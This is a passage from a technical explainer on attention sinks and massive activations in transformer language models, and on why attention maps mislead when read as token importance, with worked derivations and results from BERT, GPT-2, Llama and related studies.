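where $(W_K)_c$ is row $c$ of the head's key matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, this is a mix of the same two rows in the same proportions, whatever the text. A head can therefore learn queries that match this key reliably. To see whether the queries do match it, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon averaged the scores before softmax over all heads of a layer. Scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, whereas scores for spike tokens were slightly positive, and the softmax turns that gap into most of the attention weight.

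Massive activations supply a stable key, but a head's queries determine how much attention that key gets, so not every head has to use it. The New York study compares one head that has a sink with one that doesn't. In the head with the sink, queries lie closer to the spike token's key than to ordinary keys, while in the other they are about equally far from both. This comparison uses a two-dimensional projection (t-SNE) that can distort distances, so the measured scores are better evidence.

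Normalisation also explains why larger massive activations do not mean stronger sinks. Once a few coordinates make up nearly all of the vector's length, further growth barely changes the normalised vector. When Sun and colleagues in New York trained without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. When they trained on twice as many tokens, the largest activation fell to 1,848 and the share of heads with a sink rose to 63.3%.

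The sink also doesn't depend on one particular coordinate. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed. No two copies shared any of their three largest coordinates. In a checkpoint from early in training, removing one of the three coordinates lowered the attention on the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. So even if zeroing a single massive activation changes little, massive activations may still matter to the sink.

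### The sink as an implicit bias

A spike token has a nearly constant value vector for the same reason that it has a nearly constant key. Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon used this in 2024 to explain what massive activations do for the model. They split a head's output into the part that comes from the spike tokens, here the set $S$, and the part that comes from all others:

$$o_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O}_{\text{nearly the same for every } i} + \sum_{j \notin S} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O .$$

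For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA2-7B, $S$ contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was almost identical for all later tokens, and within each of the three layers examined, it was also very similar across several other short texts. The head thus behaves as if it had a bias, a constant vector added whatever the input. However, the sum can only be approximately constant, because its length varies with the sink share even when fixed values keep its direction the same. A head that gives the sink 0.95 of its attention at one token and 0.5 at another adds nearly twice as much of the same vector at the first. The formula also does not determine the vector's length, which may be close to zero.

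An experiment supports the idea that the values work as constants. Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in the layer where they first appear with their averages over 100 texts. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47, and its average accuracy on five question-answering tests went from 68.95% to 68.94%. Setting the same activations to zero reduced the accuracy to 36.75%. Performance therefore depends on the large values, but not measurably on how they vary from text to text.

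If a model develops massive activations to obtain a bias, then a model that already has one should not need them. To test this, Sun and colleagues gave every head of a small GPT-2 a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j + e^{s'_i}\, v'}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s'_i}}\; W_O, \qquad s'_i = \frac{q_i \cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

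They trained this model on about 2 billion tokens, along with a standard GPT-2 and one with a learned extra token at the start of every text. All three predicted equally well. The standard model and the one with the extra token developed massive activations, while the one with $k'$ and $v'$ did not. Its attention was still concentrated, but on the added key $k'$ instead of a token. Most of its attention went to $k'$, even in the first layer.

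Massive activations remained with other kinds of bias, both when $k'$ and $v'$ were fixed at zero and when the model had a learned value added to the output without a key. A key of zero always has a score of zero, so a head can use it only by making all its other scores negative. These results suggest that removing massive activations requires a key that queries can learn to match, not only a constant added to the output. However, a learned bias does not always remove them, as gpt-oss-20b shows.

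### Training models that have one without the other

The mechanism explains how massive activations can produce sinks, but not whether sinks need them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues take the strong causal view that models use massive activations to control both their attention and the compression of their representations. They found sinks and massive activations emerging together in many models, but this would also happen if sinks caused massive activations or if both had a common cause. Changing the architecture and retraining is a better test. The table shows some of the New York results, all for models with 7 billion parameters. The share of heads with a sink was measured on 64-token texts with a threshold of 0.3.

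| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalisation at the output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Squashing function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 512 heads of length 8 instead of 32 heads of length 128 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
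| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss computed only at positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

The three normalisation variants keep their sinks while the massive activations shrink by a factor of 7 to 41. A second normalisation at the output prevents any single block from adding a value in the thousands to the residual stream. DynamicTanh, the squashing function, works on each coordinate separately, so a huge coordinate no longer shrinks the others, which is the effect that made it useful for building a constant key. The DynamicTanh model still has the most sinks in the table, and they remain at the first token. Sun and colleagues say only that it does this through "alternative strategies".

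Massive activations are not necessary for sinks. The first variant alone would not show this, because its largest activation of 520 could still count as massive under the 2024 criterion, depending on the median. But the value of 92 is below the criterion's floor of 100, and that model has a sink in 42% of its heads. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that a learned gate on the value vectors eliminated massive activations while the sinks stayed.

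The evidence for the reverse case, massive activations with few sinks, is weaker. The two models in the last rows of the table have activations 8 to 10 times larger than the standard model's, but few of their heads have a sink. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly serve predictions from short contexts, since a head can use the first token to ignore distant text. But they measured the sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and these models were never trained to predict at such early positions, so they may well have sinks at the positions they were trained on. The model with 512 short heads doesn't have this problem, because its training covered all positions. Its largest activation is close to the 1,264 of LLaMA2-13B, yet only 11% of its heads have a sink. This fits Sun and colleagues' suggestion that short keys are harder to separate, in which case even a perfectly constant key gives little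 advantage.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) reports that removing the sink token's value vector can restore sinks even when massive activations are fully suppressed. This should not help if massive activations only provide a stable key, but it makes sense if they also keep the sink token from passing on information about itself. Normalisation erases most of what is specific to a spike token, so other tokens can attend to it without picking up its content. Without massive activations, attending to the first token would mix its content into every other token, and removing its value prevents this directly. The paper therefore argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the rest.

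### Gradient sinks: does the sink cause the massive activation?

Because of normalisation, later blocks receive only the direction of a token's vector, so nothing in the forward computation explains why the vector becomes so long. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients computed during training, which measure how the loss would change if each internal vector changed.

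If $y_t = \sum_s a_{ts} v_s$ is the weighted sum of values that a head computes for token $t$, the gradient for the value of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s} \mathcal L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, \nabla_{y_t} \mathcal L .$$

The attention weights that carry values forward also carry gradients back. If 2,048 tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.7, their gradients reach it with a total weight of about 1,430, while the average total over all tokens is 1. These gradients can partly cancel, so their weighted sum need not be 1,430 times larger. But Chen and colleagues prove that if the gradients share a mean $\mu$, the expected squared length of the weighted sum is at least $M^2 \lVert \mu \rVert^2$, where $M$ is the total weight. They call a token where gradients concentrate in this way a gradient sink. In six models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's gradient was typically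 10 to 100 times larger than the average over the next 31 tokens.

This is where the length of the vector matters. When a gradient $g$ passes back through RMSNorm to the residual stream $h$, its size is at most

$$\lVert \nabla_h \mathcal L \rVert \le \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}\, \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest of the learned scales. Making a token's vector 100 times longer reduces this limit to a hundredth. Chen and colleagues therefore propose that models develop massive activations in response to sinks, as a way to damp the gradients that sinks concentrate on one token.

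If so, damping these gradients by other means should make massive activations shrink and leave the sinks in place. Chen and colleagues built a modification called V-scale for this test, which replaces each value vector by

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}\; v ,$$

with $C$ learned for each head. Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If $\lVert v \rVert^2$ is a tenth of $C$, for example, the gradient shrinks to about 9% of its size in every direction except along $v$ itself, where it shrinks to 26%. The attention weights do not depend on the values of the same layer, so V-scale does not alter them directly.

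In models with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the median ratio between the first token's gradient and the average from about 40.3 to 5.6. The first token's residual stream became clearly shorter, while its sinks remained as common as before, or slightly more common in some layers. Models with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. But V-scale also shortens the values in the forward pass, which could have caused the change by itself. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 300-million-parameter model that changed only the gradients, as V-scale does, and left the values alone. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained. This control is the best evidence that the sink contributes to the massive activation, because it affects the forward computation only through training. However, it covers one small model, and Chen and colleagues studied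 only dense Llama-like models and say they cannot exclude other influences, such as the optimiser.

Evidence from other groups partly fits the hypothesis. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time in a model with 51 million parameters and found that the product of gradient size and $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. The damping thus depends on the total length of the vector, as the bound implies, and not on any single coordinate. They also point out that the bound sets only a minimum length for a given amount of damping and does not determine where growth stops. In their experiments, weight decay strongly influenced the stopping point, and the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that a gate on the attention output reduces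 both the gradient concentration and the massive activations in Pythia-410M. The gate also reduces the sinks, so we cannot tell from this result which of the three drives the others.

The gradient hypothesis would also explain the GPT-2 experiment with $k'$ and $v'$. Gradients that flow into $v'$ end in a learned parameter and never reach a token's residual stream, so no token needs a long vector to damp them. A learned extra token does have a residual stream, and the model trained with one kept its massive activations. The models trained only on late positions are harder to explain. If they had few sinks, there would be little concentrated gradient to damp, and the hypothesis would not explain their activations above 30,000. If they have sinks at late positions, large activations would be expected. Measuring their sinks on long texts would show which is the case.

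The two directions of causation can both hold. During training, a sink can encourage the growth of massive activations, and in the trained model those activations provide the key and the harmless value that the sink depends on.

### What one phenomenon reveals about the other

In standard Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, massive activations are a good guide to where sinks will be. A reader can find which columns of an attention map to distrust by looking for tokens with extreme values in the middle layers. This works only between the step-up and step-down blocks. In Qwen3-8B, massive activations enter at the end of layer 7, so a sink in the attention of layers 1 to 7 must have another cause.

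Massive activations give a token a stable key in every head, but a particular head's queries may not match that key, so only that head's attention map shows whether it attends to the token. The size of the activations also does not measure how strong the sink is.

Conversely, the absence of massive activations is not evidence that an attention map is free of sinks. Developers may suppress extreme values to store activations at low precision, for example, and the resulting model can still have a sink in over 40% of its heads. A sink without massive activations may also carry more of its token's own content, because normalisation no longer erases that content. It is then less safe to assume that the first column of the map is unrelated to the text, and readers have to examine the token's value vector directly.

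## What goes wrong when attention weights are read as importance?

An attention weight sets how much of a token's value vector a head adds to its output. People who read it as importance assume that a token with a larger weight has a larger effect on the prediction. In 2019, four years before anyone used the term "attention sink", researchers found cases where this assumption fails.

### Separators in BERT and the first token in GPT-2

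BERT reads two passages at once, with a separator token called SEP after each. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments, most of them 128 tokens long, through a BERT model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to SEP. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, the two SEP tokens would together receive about 1/64 of it.

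More than 90% of SEP's own attention went to the two SEP tokens. This is evidence against the idea that other tokens attend to SEP because it collects information about the whole passage, since SEP should then attend broadly to the passage. Clark and colleagues therefore suggested that attending to SEP is a "no-op", which a head performs when its function does not apply to the current token.

To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for SEP become very small, so a little more or less attention to it hardly changes the output. With $p_j = x_j W_V W_O$ for the projected value vector of token $j$, the gradient is

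$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial a_{ij}} = \nabla_{o_i}\mathcal L \cdot p_j .$$

The gradient is small if $p_j$ is short or if it points in a direction that barely affects the loss. The gradient also describes only small changes to one weight, with all others held fixed. The result therefore supports the no-op hypothesis, but it does not show that BERT could do without SEP.

Vig and Belinkov (2019) reported in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* that the smallest GPT-2 gives 57% of its attention to the first token of a sentence, and some heads give it more than 97%. Their sentences averaged about 28 tokens. At that length, the first token would get about 14% if each token's attention were spread evenly over itself and the tokens before it. They called this pattern "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis because tokens seemed to attend to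 the first token by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant.

### Ranking tokens by the attention they receive

The simplest way to use an attention map is to add up each column and call the tokens with the highest totals the most important. In a model with a causal mask, this goes wrong even without a sink. If every token attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, token $j$ in a text of $T$ tokens receives

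$$\sum_{i=j}^{T} \frac{1}{i} .$$

If each of 64 tokens attends equally to itself and every earlier token, the first token receives a total attention of 4.74 and the last receives 0.016, about 300 times less. Dividing each total by the number of tokens that can attend to that position reduces the ratio to 4.7. A sink at the first token adds to its advantage.

Using only the row of the token that makes the prediction avoids the problem of unequal columns, but it doesn't remove the sink. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, include raw last-layer attention among the importance scores they compare for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, though they note that it need not reflect what a token contributes. They examine a test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and measures how the prediction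 changes. The attention weights in one row sum to 1, so if they are used as scores, the test keeps one token on average. If the first token is a sink with a weight of 0.7, the test keeps it 70% of the time. Huang and Chan propose raising all of a method's scores to a common power so that every method keeps the same number of tokens on average. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't change how each method ranks the tokens, so the sink still ranks first.

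Deleting the first token from the ranking is not enough if the model has other sinks. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a method for finding which passage in a long prompt caused a model's answer. A baseline that averages attention weights gave noisy results because attention within each passage tended to concentrate on a few tokens, such as periods. When several passages could each have produced the answer, attention was also divided among them. If two equally useful passages split a weight of 0.2, each scores 0.1 and may rank below a passage that helped less. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which looks for malicious instructions in the material an AI agent reads, also reports that some tokens of such an instruction can have low attention weights.

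### Averaging maps over heads

People often average the attention maps of many heads into one. Suppose a layer has 12 heads and the current token is a pronoun. One head gives 0.8 of its attention to the name that the pronoun refers to, 0.1 to the first token and 0.1 to other words. The other 11 heads have no function for this token, and each gives 0.9 to the first token and 0.1 to the previous token.

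| Method | First token | Previous token | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the heads | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Average, then delete the first token and rescale | – | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Delete the first token and rescale in each head, then average | – | 0.92 | 0.07 |

A plain average over heads hides the one head that attends to the name. Deleting the first token does not fix this, because the small weights that the 11 idle heads place on other tokens add up to more than the active head's 0.8. Rescaling each head before averaging makes the problem worse, because it multiplies those small weights by 10.

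Averages over the heads of a real model have the same bright first column. Ran-Milo and colleagues plotted the average attention over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, and the stripe at the first token dominates the map. Such a plot is good evidence that a sink exists, but a reader can learn little from it about how the other words relate to one another.

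### Reading low entropy as focus

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one row of the map, it is

$$H = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij} ,$$

which is zero if all the attention goes to one token and $\ln T$ if it spreads evenly over $T$ tokens. People often take a low value to mean that a head has picked out something specific. If $s$ is the sink share and $H'$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1, then

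$$H = -s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s) + (1-s)\,H' .$$

Suppose a head gives the first of 64 tokens a weight of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 63. Then $H'$ is $\ln 63$, or 4.14, the highest value possible, but $H$ is only 0.41. A head that gives 0.95 to a relevant name and spreads the rest evenly also has an entropy of 0.41, so we can't tell from $H$ alone whether a head is attending to a relevant token.

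Vig and Belinkov avoided this by removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weights before computing entropy. They also excluded tokens with more than 90% of their attention on the first token, since almost nothing remained to measure. After this correction, one head in GPT-2 had an entropy of 0.41 because it attends to individual words in repeated phrases, on average 14 tokens back. Without the correction, the idle head above would have almost the same entropy, assuming Vig and Belinkov used natural logarithms.

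Clark and colleagues measured the entropy of each head's attention in BERT and found especially broad heads in the lower layers. They do not mention removing SEP for this calculation. If they kept it, part of the entropy difference between the lower and middle layers may come from the middle layers' attention to SEP.

### Labelling a head by its dominant pattern

In BERT's head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10), direct objects attend to their verbs. The object attends most to the correct verb in 86.8% of cases, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places to the left. But words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP in this head. If direct objects make up 5% of the tokens and every other token gives SEP 90% of its attention, then SEP receives at least 85.5% of the head's total attention. Someone who labelled the head by the token that receives the most attention would call it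 a separator head and miss its function. The apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues describe in Gemma 7B could be mislabelled in the same way.

This matters for claims about how many heads do useful work. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of over 150 studies, cites an analysis in which fewer than half of the heads in fine-tuned BERT models had a varied pattern that might encode linguistic relations. Many of the others had vertical stripes at CLS, SEP and punctuation. The survey concludes that most heads do not directly encode any non-trivial linguistic information. Head 8-10 is a reason to treat that conclusion with caution, because a stripe shows what a head does at most tokens, and the head may still perform another function at a few.

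Researchers can also credit a head with a function it may not have. Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention connects grammatically related words. The highest-scoring head in GPT-2 scored 0.42, but it attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. Neighbouring tokens in their data have a 42% chance of being grammatically related, so the score reflects how often neighbouring tokens are related and gives no evidence that the head responds to grammar.

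### Comparing heads whose sink shares differ

Suppose head A gives the first token 0.97 and a name 0.015, while head B gives the first token 0.10 and the name 0.09. In the raw maps, the name gets six times as much attention from head B as from head A. If the first token (the sink) is excluded and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the name gets 0.5 from head A and only 0.1 from head B. The raw weights are the better starting point for estimating how much of the name's value vector each head passes on. The rescaled weights are better for finding which word each head attends to most apart from the sink, but they hide that head A does very little here.

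Sink strength can also differ between heads of the same model. *Surgery* (2026) reports a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Comparing the attention weights of an early and a late head may therefore mainly measure how much each attends to the sink.

Vig and Belinkov's data show how an attention sink can affect a statistic even after attention to the sink is excluded. They measured how much of each head's attention comes from nouns, verbs, punctuation and so on, leaving out attention to the first token without rescaling the rest. In GPT-2's first layers, the shares nearly matched how common each type of word is. They explain that tokens in these layers give the first token little attention, so almost all their attention remains in the count. In deeper layers, a token that gives 0.97 of its attention to the first token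 adds only 0.03 to the count. A word type can then appear to supply most of a head's attention because its tokens attend less to the first token. This may be real specialisation, but in when the head is active rather than what it attends to.

### Pruning tokens by attention

A system that runs a language model can save memory by discarding the keys and values of tokens that receive little attention. If it adds up the attention each token has received since the start of the text, it tends to keep old tokens over recent ones, because these column totals are biased toward tokens that have had longer to accumulate attention.

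The first token is a special case because removing it changes all the other weights. If its share is $s$, the softmax multiplies every remaining weight by $1/(1-s)$. If the share is 0.9, a head that added almost nothing from the ordinary tokens now adds ten times as much of their value vectors. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-13B predicted very badly without the first four tokens, but it predicted almost as well as before when line breaks replaced them.

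A high attention weight on the first token therefore correctly indicates that the token should be kept, but for a reason unrelated to its meaning. Removing the token on the grounds that it contributes little would break the model. According to Su and colleagues, many methods for compressing the stored keys and values now deliberately preserve sink tokens.

### How attention rollout compounds the sink

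In a deep layer, the vector at each position already contains information from other positions, so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word that stood there in the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers:

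$$R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)}, \qquad P = R^{(L)} R^{(L-1)} \cdots R^{(1)} .$$

The rollout score $P_{ij}$ is an estimate of how much of input token $j$ is in the vector of token $i$ after $L$ layers. Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. The rank correlation between the final layer's scores and the effect of blanking out each word was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. But this model had no causal mask, and they warned that in models with one, rollout would be biased towards the initial tokens unless users first corrected for how many tokens each position can see.

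A sink makes this bias extreme. Suppose every later token gives the first token 0.7 of its attention in every layer. After mixing with the identity, each layer moves 0.35 of the remaining share to the first token and leaves 0.65 elsewhere. Nothing moves back, because the first token attends only to itself. After $L$ layers, the first token's share is

$$P_{i1} = 1 - 0.65^{L} .$$

The sink token's share is 92.5% after 6 layers and 99.4% after 12. After 32 layers, all the other tokens together hold about one millionth of the total.

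The calculation assumes the same sink share in every layer, although sinks are often weak in the lowest layers. It also treats an attention weight as an amount of information, ignoring value vectors and feed-forward blocks. The assumption of equal mixing matters just as much. If attention makes up a share $\lambda$ of each layer's mixture, the first token's share after $L$ layers is $1-(1-0.7\lambda)^L$, which is only 58% for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $L = 12$.

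Rollout can assign nearly all its weight to the first token even without a sink. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the product of causal attention maps converges exponentially to the first token as layers are added, whatever the text. Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so each layer moves some of the rollout weight to earlier tokens, and the causal mask prevents it from moving back to later ones. The theorem covers attention without a residual stream and assumes that the weight matrices stay bounded.

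*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of rollout with measured influence in ten pretrained models. It measured influence by how strongly the predicted token's probability responds to small changes in each input token, averaged by position. This influence was often highest at both ends of the text. The gap between a rollout's profile across positions and the measured one was the average distance influence must be moved to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the gap was 0.62 for rollout without a residual stream, 0.60 with equal mixing and 0.09 with a mixing share estimated separately for each layer.

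These figures do not measure how much damage sinks do. For half of the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced the learned attention with a fixed pattern that depends only on distance, so no learned sink was present, and equal mixing still failed. For the other half, they took value vectors into account. Their estimate of the mixing share also depends on the combined length of all token vectors, which massive activations in a single token can dominate. The close match therefore does not show that the estimate is right for each ordinary token.

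*AtMan* (2023) tests rollout in a setting closer to everyday use, with a generative model on the question-answering dataset SQuAD. Rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that suppresses tokens and observes the effect on the output. Sinks may not be the main reason for the gap, because rollout also does not depend on which answer the model gave. On images, rollout's artefacts appeared at the last two patches, not the first.

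### What deleting special tokens loses

Despite the sink, a head's attention can still be informative where the head's function applies. One BERT head correctly links a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for always choosing the nearest mention and 69% for a rule-based system. Clark and colleagues ignored CLS and SEP when they tested heads on grammatical relations, and they report that this made little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

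But ignoring special tokens is not always safe. Rogers and colleagues object that if a model uses its attention to special tokens, conclusions based only on attention between words are unjustified. For example, CLS may hold some of the information about sentence structure, which would be missing from the word-to-word map. Fine-tuning can also change how much attention CLS and SEP receive, depending on the task.

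*AttnTrace* goes further and scores a passage using only the attention on its sink tokens, on the suspicion that periods and similar tokens gather information about their sentences. *AgentWatcher* uses sink tokens to locate relevant text and keeps the words around those tokens. The suspicion needs a check like the one Clark and colleagues made for SEP. Sun and colleagues at New York University found that several early heads in Llama and Qwen models make periods attend mainly to themselves, which is evidence against the suspicion in those heads. A period could still help to locate a relevant passage without storing its content.

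The share of attention that goes to the sink is also informative. In head 8-10, low attention to SEP helps identify the tokens where the head is active. Deleting SEP and rescaling the remaining weights removes this information, because a row with 0.95 on SEP and a row with 0.05 on SEP then both sum to 1.

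## Does multiplying by the value vector's length correct the map?

Deleting a sink's column removes the sink even when the head's output depends on it. A more careful correction keeps the column and multiplies every attention weight by the length of the value vector it scales, which shrinks sinks with short vectors. This largely works for the separator token in BERT, and it improves results in a translation test. But the benefit depends on how short the sink's vector is and on a choice of zero point that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

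### From weights to lengths

Some models, including BERT, add a learned constant $b_V$ to every value vector. The projected value vector of token $j$ and the output of the head are then

$$f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j) .$$

Token $j$ contributes the vector $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ to this sum. Attention weights are positive, so the length of that vector is

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert .$$

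Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed reading this product instead of the weight. They call the method norm-based analysis, and others call the product value-weighted attention. The weights alone show the same pattern only if all projected value vectors are equally long.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens, the first of which is a sink, and that the projected values have only two coordinates:

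| Token | Attention weight | Projected value | Length | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.7 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 29% |
| Second | 0.2 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 42% |
| Third | 0.1 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.14 | 29% |

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector lowers the sink's share from 70% to 29%, and the second token now ranks first. The head's output is (0.16, 0.10). The products ignore the vectors' directions, so they do not show that the sink partly cancels the other two tokens' contributions to this output.

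### What the correction changes in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT-base, using 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues collected, which averaged 122 tokens. They first checked how much the length $\lVert f(x)\rVert$ varies within a head, and found that its standard deviation was on average 22% of the mean. In one head of layer 2, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the contributions of two tokens with the same attention weight could differ by a factor of about 13.

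In the plain weights, CLS, SEP, periods and commas stand out. In the value-weighted map, their contributions were generally small. Kobayashi and colleagues show this as curves without printing the values, but they do give the rank correlation between weight and length, which is −1 if the two have exactly opposite orders and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Token attended to | Rank correlation between weight and length |
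|---|---|
| SEP | −0.69 |
| CLS | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

More attention to SEP therefore tends to go with a shorter projected value vector. This supports the view that attention to SEP is a no-op more directly than Clark's gradients did. The relation is much weaker for CLS and punctuation, so either may still contribute a good deal in a particular head.

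The correction also changes how ordinary words compare with one another, which deleting SEP from the raw map would not do. Common words tend to have shorter projected value vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and the average length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

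In BERT, the head's matrices account for most of the variation in the value vectors' lengths. The lengths of the input vectors $x_j$ varied by only 12% on average, whereas each head that Kobayashi and colleagues examined stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others. RMSNorm gives all vectors the same length before applying a learned scale. In models that use it, a short value vector at the sink must therefore result from the direction of its input, which the scale and the head's matrices map close to zero.

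### A test on translated words

The BERT results show that the correction reduces the scores of special tokens, but not that it ranks the remaining tokens better. Translation can partly test the ranking, because people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. Kobayashi and colleagues trained small German-to-English transformers with five random seeds. For each English word, they picked the German token with the highest attention weight and, separately, the one with the highest value-weighted attention, then compared each choice with human alignments. To score a whole layer, they added the weighted vectors of all its heads and took the length of the sum.

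A translation model reads the English word it has just produced and predicts the next one, so a layer's attention may match either word. The table gives the alignment error rates for both, where lower is better:

| Method | Matched to the word just read | Matched to the word being predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Value-weighted attention, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |

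For comparison, fast_align and GIZA++, two programs built for this task, score 28.4 and 21.0. In models with eight heads per layer instead of four, value weighting reduced the best layer's error from 38.7 to 26.3 for the word just read.

Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the marker at the end of the German sentence. Like a sink, it attracted heavy attention but had short value vectors. They counted an alignment to this marker as no alignment, so a head that attended mostly to it scored badly on the raw weights. Ignoring the marker and taking the next-highest weight might recover part of the gain, but the published comparison does not include that simpler method.

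The human alignments also mark words that correspond in meaning, which are not always the words the model relied on. A large value-weighted total does not identify a layer worth reading. For the word being predicted, the layer with the largest average had an error rate of 83.0, about twice that of the best layer.

### How short the sink's vector has to be

Let $s$ be the sink share, and let $r$ be the length of the sink's projected value vector divided by the average length of the others, weighted by the attention they receive. After the correction, the sink's share is

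$$\frac{s\,r}{s\,r + 1 - s} .$$

If a sink receives 90% of the attention and its value vector is half as long as the others, it keeps 82% of the total after the correction. It keeps 47% if its vector is a tenth as long, and 8% if it is a hundredth as long. A sink can therefore dominate the corrected map even when its value vector is by far the shortest in the text.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the first token's value vector in language models as near zero. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can instead dominate a head's output at many positions. Both can be true of different heads, so the length has to be measured in the head under study. A sink with a short value vector may still matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding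 Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that turning head outputs towards the sink's value vector, without changing the outputs' length, improved performance in models that take several kinds of input, such as sound and images.

Multiplying by the value vector's length also doesn't correct an average over heads. In the earlier pronoun example, one head attended to the right name and 11 idle heads attended mostly to the first token. If the first token's value vector is a twentieth as long as the others, summing the products of attention weight and vector length over all 12 heads raises the name's share from 7% to 32%. But the previous token gets 44%, because each idle head places a small weight on it and its vector has ordinary length. The sink no longer hides the name, but the ranking is the same as if one had deleted the first column of the average.

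### Effective attention

A year before Kobayashi's paper, *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a different correction, which removes the part of the attention weights that the value vectors cancel.

Write the projected value vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix $Z$, one row per token. If $a_i$ is the row of attention weights for token $i$, the head's output is $a_i Z$. Every projected value has passed through a value vector of length $d_h$, which is 64 in BERT, so at most 64 rows of $Z$ can be linearly independent. In a text of $T > 64$ tokens, some combinations of rows must therefore add up to zero. Each is a list of numbers $n$, one per token, for which

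$$n Z = 0, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad (a_i + n)\,Z = a_i Z .$$

Adding $n$ to the attention weights leaves the output exactly as it was. All such lists together form the left null space of $Z$, which has at least $T - d_h$ dimensions. Effective attention is what remains of the weights after subtracting their projection onto this space:

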